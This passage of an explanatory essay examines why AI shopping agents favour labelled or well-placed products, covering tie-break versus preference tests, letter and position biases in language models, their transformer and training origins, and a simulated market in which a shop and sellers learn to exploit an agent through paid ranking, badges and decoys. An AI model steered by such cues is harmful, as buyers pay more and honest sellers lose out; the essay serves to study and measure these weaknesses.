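No number of trials at equal prices would tell these agents apart, because the label adds 2.94 to the kettle's score for both. In the conditional logit, that gives a 95% probability of choosing the labeled kettle. But an extra dollar lowers the score by 294 for the strict agent and by 0.147 for the lax one. Dividing 2.94 by these numbers gives the label a price equivalent of one cent for the strict agent and $20 for the lax one.

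The experimenter can distinguish them only by making the labelled kettle more expensive, and one cent is enough. Shulman's one-cent surcharge on pencils was such a test. As with Amazon's Nova Micro, the lax agent's $20 comes mostly from inattention to price, because the agent would buy an unlabelled kettle 19% of the time even if it cost $10 more.

A less consistent preference can be the stronger one. If each extra dollar lowered a kettle's score by 0.02, an agent that picks the labelled kettle only 70% of the time would pay about $42 more for the label.

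### Five explanations for the same 95%

At least five explanations fit a near-total preference between equivalent products, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The agent uses a fixed tie-break, such as "take the first" | It still takes the first kettle when the second is visibly cheaper |
| The agent infers quality or demand from the cue | An irrelevant sentence of the same length works just as well |
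| Training left a habit of favouring certain words or places | Retraining on examples that balance those words or places leaves the preference unchanged |
| The agent prefers a product's name | The choice stays with the same listing after the experimenter exchanges the names |
| The request demands a winner | The preference remains when "no difference" is an allowed answer |

Several of these explanations can be true together. An agent might have learned its tie-break in training and use it only because it has to choose one product. The explanation can also differ between cues for the same model. For GPT-4o, the effect of the sentence about a serial number looks like a tie-break, since a tiny price difference cancelled its near-total advantage. The much larger premium for a best-seller claim fits an inference better.

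The best-known evidence for the tie-break explanation comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. *Utility Engineering* concludes that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the answers over both orders also made the models' other choices easier to predict, which supports this conclusion.

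Both findings would also occur if GPT-4o valued the car at $3,500 and treated the letter A as worth $1,000. It would give the same six answers, and averaging over the orders would still help because it cancels the bonus for A. A direct test would be to offer the model $3,000 as option A and $3,100 as option B. A model that uses the letter only to break ties should take the $3,100, whereas one that treats A as worth $1,000 should take the $3,000.

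Always answering with the same letter can also hide a model's preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and collected 40 answers to each from every model, half with the options in one order and half with them swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials of both orders. Averaging the two orders gave exactly 50% for each side, as expected from a model with evenly balanced values. Won and colleagues call a dilemma *locked* if the most common letter is the same in both orders.

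How often a model locked onto one letter depended on how the researchers reached it. Opus locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription client, 39% through the API without reasoning, and 22% with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100% in a client with a tight output limit to 22% with reasoning. A model that answered at random would lock on about 34%. Opus and DeepSeek may have had preferences that the letter habit hid, or they may have formed them while reasoning. Either way, the constant letter wasn't a settled judgement that the two sides were equal. The dilemmas weren't about shopping, but an agent that picks the left-hand kettle in both orders of a swap test may likewise not have compared the kettles.

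### Letting the agent call a tie

Experiments outside shopping show how to test whether the request to choose creates the preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two answers to a moral dilemma, and counts them separately when ranking a model's values. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tells the model that the user is indifferent, for example between vivid and muted finishes. In separate tasks, the model reports what the description states, must pick an option, or may choose an answer that expresses indifference.

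The same three tasks would work for the kettles. Suppose an agent correctly reports that the user is indifferent, and picks the labelled kettle 95% of the time when it must choose. If it answers "no difference" when allowed to, it was only breaking a tie when it picked the labelled kettle. If it still picks the labelled kettle, it is adding its own preference to the user's.

*On Psychology of AI* (2025) had models rate job candidates one at a time, from 1 to 5, and then compared the scores in 200 pairs. In each pair, one description listed the positive characteristics first and the other listed the negative ones first. Claude scored both candidates equally in 77.5% of pairs and ChatGPT in 67.5%, so having to pick a winner may explain much of these models' behavior when they see both candidates together. Gemini scored them equally in only 39.5% of pairs and gave the "negative first" candidate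 the higher score in 59%, which having to pick a winner can't explain. However, a five-point scale can't record a small preference, so equal scores don't prove that a model has none.

### One model is not a crowd

Cherep and colleagues report that agents' responses to ratings, prices, cues and order were often 3 to 10 times as large as people's. But running one model 100 times is like asking one person the same question 100 times, whereas a human average combines people with different tastes.

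Suppose half of all shoppers always buy the steel kettle and half always buy the plastic one. Every shopper is perfectly consistent, but steel's share of purchases is only 50%. If a model picks steel every time, steel's share of its choices is 100%, which is far above the shoppers' average even though the model is no more consistent than any one of them.

Tastes also affect how many percentage points a cue adds. Suppose a "best seller" label on the steel kettle adds 1 to its score for everyone. A model with no preference between steel and plastic then goes from choosing steel 50% of the time to 73%, a gain of 23 points. In a crowd where half the shoppers prefer steel by a score of 3 and half prefer plastic by the same amount, the steel lovers go from 95% to 98% and the plastic lovers from 5% to 12%, so the average rises from 50% to 55%. The label is equally strong in both cases, but the crowd's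 gain is less than a quarter as large. A single model with strong tastes would also show a small gain, but its tastes would be clear from a starting rate far from 50%. The crowd's tastes can't be seen in its starting rate because they average out to 50%.

We can't tell from ABxLab's human data how much this matters, because each trial has only one human answer and no participant saw the fully matched pairs. In a fairer comparison, each participant would see the same matched pairs repeatedly, mixed with other questions so that they don't repeat a remembered answer. Alternatively, researchers could give the model descriptions of users whose tastes vary as much as people's do, then compare the model's average with the human average.

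*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) put questions from psychology studies to a GPT model many times and found that some got almost the same answer in every run. The researchers then reversed the order of the answer choices. About two-thirds of the near-unanimous answers stayed above 90%, including a preference for a movie star's kiss that all runs shared in both orders. The rest fell to 90% or lower, and the paper describes an order effect much larger than is typical of people. Near-unanimity can therefore come from a stable preference or from the layout of the question, and comparing the model with a more varied group of people doesn't show which.

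### Where order habits come from

Much of the research on order effects uses multiple-choice tests. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the answers could change a model's performance by 13% or more. Later summaries of the research disagree on the largest change, which is 75% in *GYROval* and 85% in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026). Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the effect to position bias when a model is uncertain between its top choices, which resembles a tie-break. Zheng and colleagues instead traced it to the option letters, arguing that a model may favour the letter "A" wherever it appears in the list.

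This dispute matters for shopping tests that ask for a one-word answer such as "Left", because a preference for that word would look like a preference for the left-hand kettle. Experimenters can separate the two preferences by giving the kettles random codes as names. The dispute matters less in ABxLab, where the agent clicks a button on a product page.

Recent models do better on such tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and compared each model's best and worst scores. With no worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. With that same prompt, however, GPT-5.2's gap was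 20.8 points in Chinese. Models trained to reason at length were, in the paper's words, "nearly immune to position bias".

That immunity may not extend to equivalent products. Every MMLU question has a correct answer, so the test measures whether position overrides knowledge. A model that uses position only to choose between otherwise equal options could still score perfectly. GPT-5 Nano, which also reasons before answering, strongly favoured the product it viewed second in ABxLab's fully matched pairs.

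The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, may partly explain this. It processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every word draw information from the text, and a *causal mask* limits this to the word itself and earlier words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, with attention alone, this limit favours the beginning of a text more as the number of layers grows.

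A text of three words shows why. If each word draws equally on itself and all earlier words, the third word contains a third of each after one layer. In the next layer, it again draws equally on all three, but the first word now also makes up half of the second word and a third of the third. The first word's share is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%. Each row of the table shows how much each word contributes to the last position, which the model uses to predict what comes next.

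| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Attention only, two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half attention, half carried over, two layers | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The bottom row adds *residual connections*, which carry part of each word's information unchanged into the next layer. In Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues' *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), these connections favour recent text, as do the signals that mark how far apart two words are. Together with the causal mask, they can leave the middle of the text with the least influence, as in the bottom row. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, adding residual connections of varying strength to the attention-only theory cut the average gap between predicted and measured influence by about 85%.

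The low point in the middle resembles the pattern that Wadi and Ma found when agents decided which listings to open. But these theories describe how much a passage influences the next word, not whether it helps a product. If a passage mentions a kettle's loose lid, greater influence could make an agent less likely to choose that kettle.

Training also affects which positions a model favours. When Wu and colleagues trained small models on tasks whose answers came mostly from the first or last item, the models learned to favour both ends if they could encode position. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on two memory tasks used with people. Models trained to recall a whole list did better on early items, those trained to recall only the latest items did better on late ones, and those trained on both tasks did worse on items in the middle. The paper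 interprets this pattern as a good adaptation to the tasks, given the model's design, and not simply as a defect.

Other biases also seem to originate mainly in the first stage of training, *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data used in the second stage, *fine-tuning*, between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They repeated the training with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including anchoring and framing. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning still had large effects. T5's tendency to accept valid arguments more readily when their conclusions are believable rose from −0.03 to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1.

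OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of training data from those of architecture. Both models are small by current standards, and the 32 biases don't include a preference for best-seller labels. For shopping agents, a Gemini 2.5 Flash update reversed a row preference, which suggests that a provider can change how product order affects choices during routine development, though Google may have changed more than the training.

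None of this shows what happens inside a model when it picks one of two kettles. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which analyses order effects in multiple-choice tests, leaves the internal mechanisms to future work. It also warns that reducing an order effect may not improve the answers, because a model can be consistently wrong.

### How a free tie-break can still do harm

When many buyers use the same assistant, its consistent preference between equivalent products can harm them as a group, even if no individual purchase is worse. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask an assistant for a kettle, and two makers sell equally good ones at $40, but only one kettle has a sales label. If the assistant chose at random, each maker would sell about 50,000. If it picks the labelled kettle 95% of the time, one maker sells 95,000 and the other 5,000. No buyer is worse off that month, but the second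 maker may stop selling kettles, and the first can then raise its price. Human shoppers with their own habits would be less likely to all favour the same maker. Purchases also concentrated on a few products in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues.

At a profit of $5 per kettle, the 45,000 extra sales from winning the tie-break earn the seller $225,000 a month, while adding "best seller" to a listing costs almost nothing. A false claim breaks consumer law in many countries, but a true one works just as well. The rival can add a label too, which would restore the tie and leave neither seller with an advantage.

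How long the advantage lasts depends on the strength of the preference. If the label is worth one cent to the agent, the rival can win back most of the sales by charging $39.98. If it is worth $20, the rival would have to halve its price to win back half the sales, and the maker of the labelled product could charge well over $40 and still sell more. Measuring the label's price equivalent therefore matters even when the preference initially costs buyers nothing.

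A position effect benefits the shop, because the shop controls the page. It can charge a seller up to $225,000 for the first place, which is what that place is worth to the seller, and sellers may raise prices to recover the fee.

### A simulated market that exploits the agent

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what could happen when a shop and its sellers both discover such weaknesses. The collusion is *vertical* because the shop and the sellers are at different levels of the market, and *tacit* because each repeats what proved profitable without ever communicating with the others.

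The market has six sellers, whose products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90 and in price from 0.32 to 0.49. In each of 20,000 rounds, the shop decides how far payments from sellers affect the ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to write its description. All of them learn by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually repeats the best one. The agent doesn't learn. It gives every product a score and chooses by the logit formula:

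score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The bonuses include 0.90 for any of the top three places, a further 0.40 for first place, 0.15 for last place and 1.20 for a badge. Affonso measures the result as *consumer surplus*, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 simulations.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the shop ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
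| The sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| The shop | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| The shop and the sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers acting alone make buyers better off. The makers of better products earn more per sale, so they can spend more on their descriptions, and the agent buys more of the good products. This reverses once the shop ranks by payment, because a seller of a poor product can then buy a place near the top. The combined loss to buyers was 37.1%, compared with 17.4% if the two effects simply added up. With the position bonuses as the only bias, the loss was 29.4%. When buyers overrode half of the agent's choices, the loss was still 15.1%. Affonso argues that competition law would struggle with such a market because it relies on finding agreements, and there are none here.

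The simulation uses no real language model, so its results depend on the numbers in the score. The bonuses for first and last place come from research on how well models retrieve facts from long texts, not shopping. The larger bonus for the top three places comes from a shopping test, ACES, but there it applied to the top row of a grid of eight products, whereas the simulation uses a list of six.

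The weights on quality and price matter even more. Without any bonuses, the formula gives the best product a 17.1% chance of selection and the worst 16.2%, so the agent barely distinguishes between them. If the products were otherwise equal, the position bonuses would give first place 31% of choices and fourth place 9%. Position dominates largely because the formula gives so little weight to anything else. Ratings and prices had much more influence on most of the real agents in ABxLab. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra loss from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 10.6.

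An agent with these weights and no bonuses would choose almost at random and get an average surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that the exploited agent gets. The position effect helps the modelled agent whenever the shop puts good products first, so the 37.1% is mainly what the agent loses when the shop stops ranking products honestly. Removing the position effect would protect buyers only if the agent could also recognise a good product by itself. Running the same market with real models in place of the formula would show how well they recognise good products and how much a shop could still earn by selling the top places.
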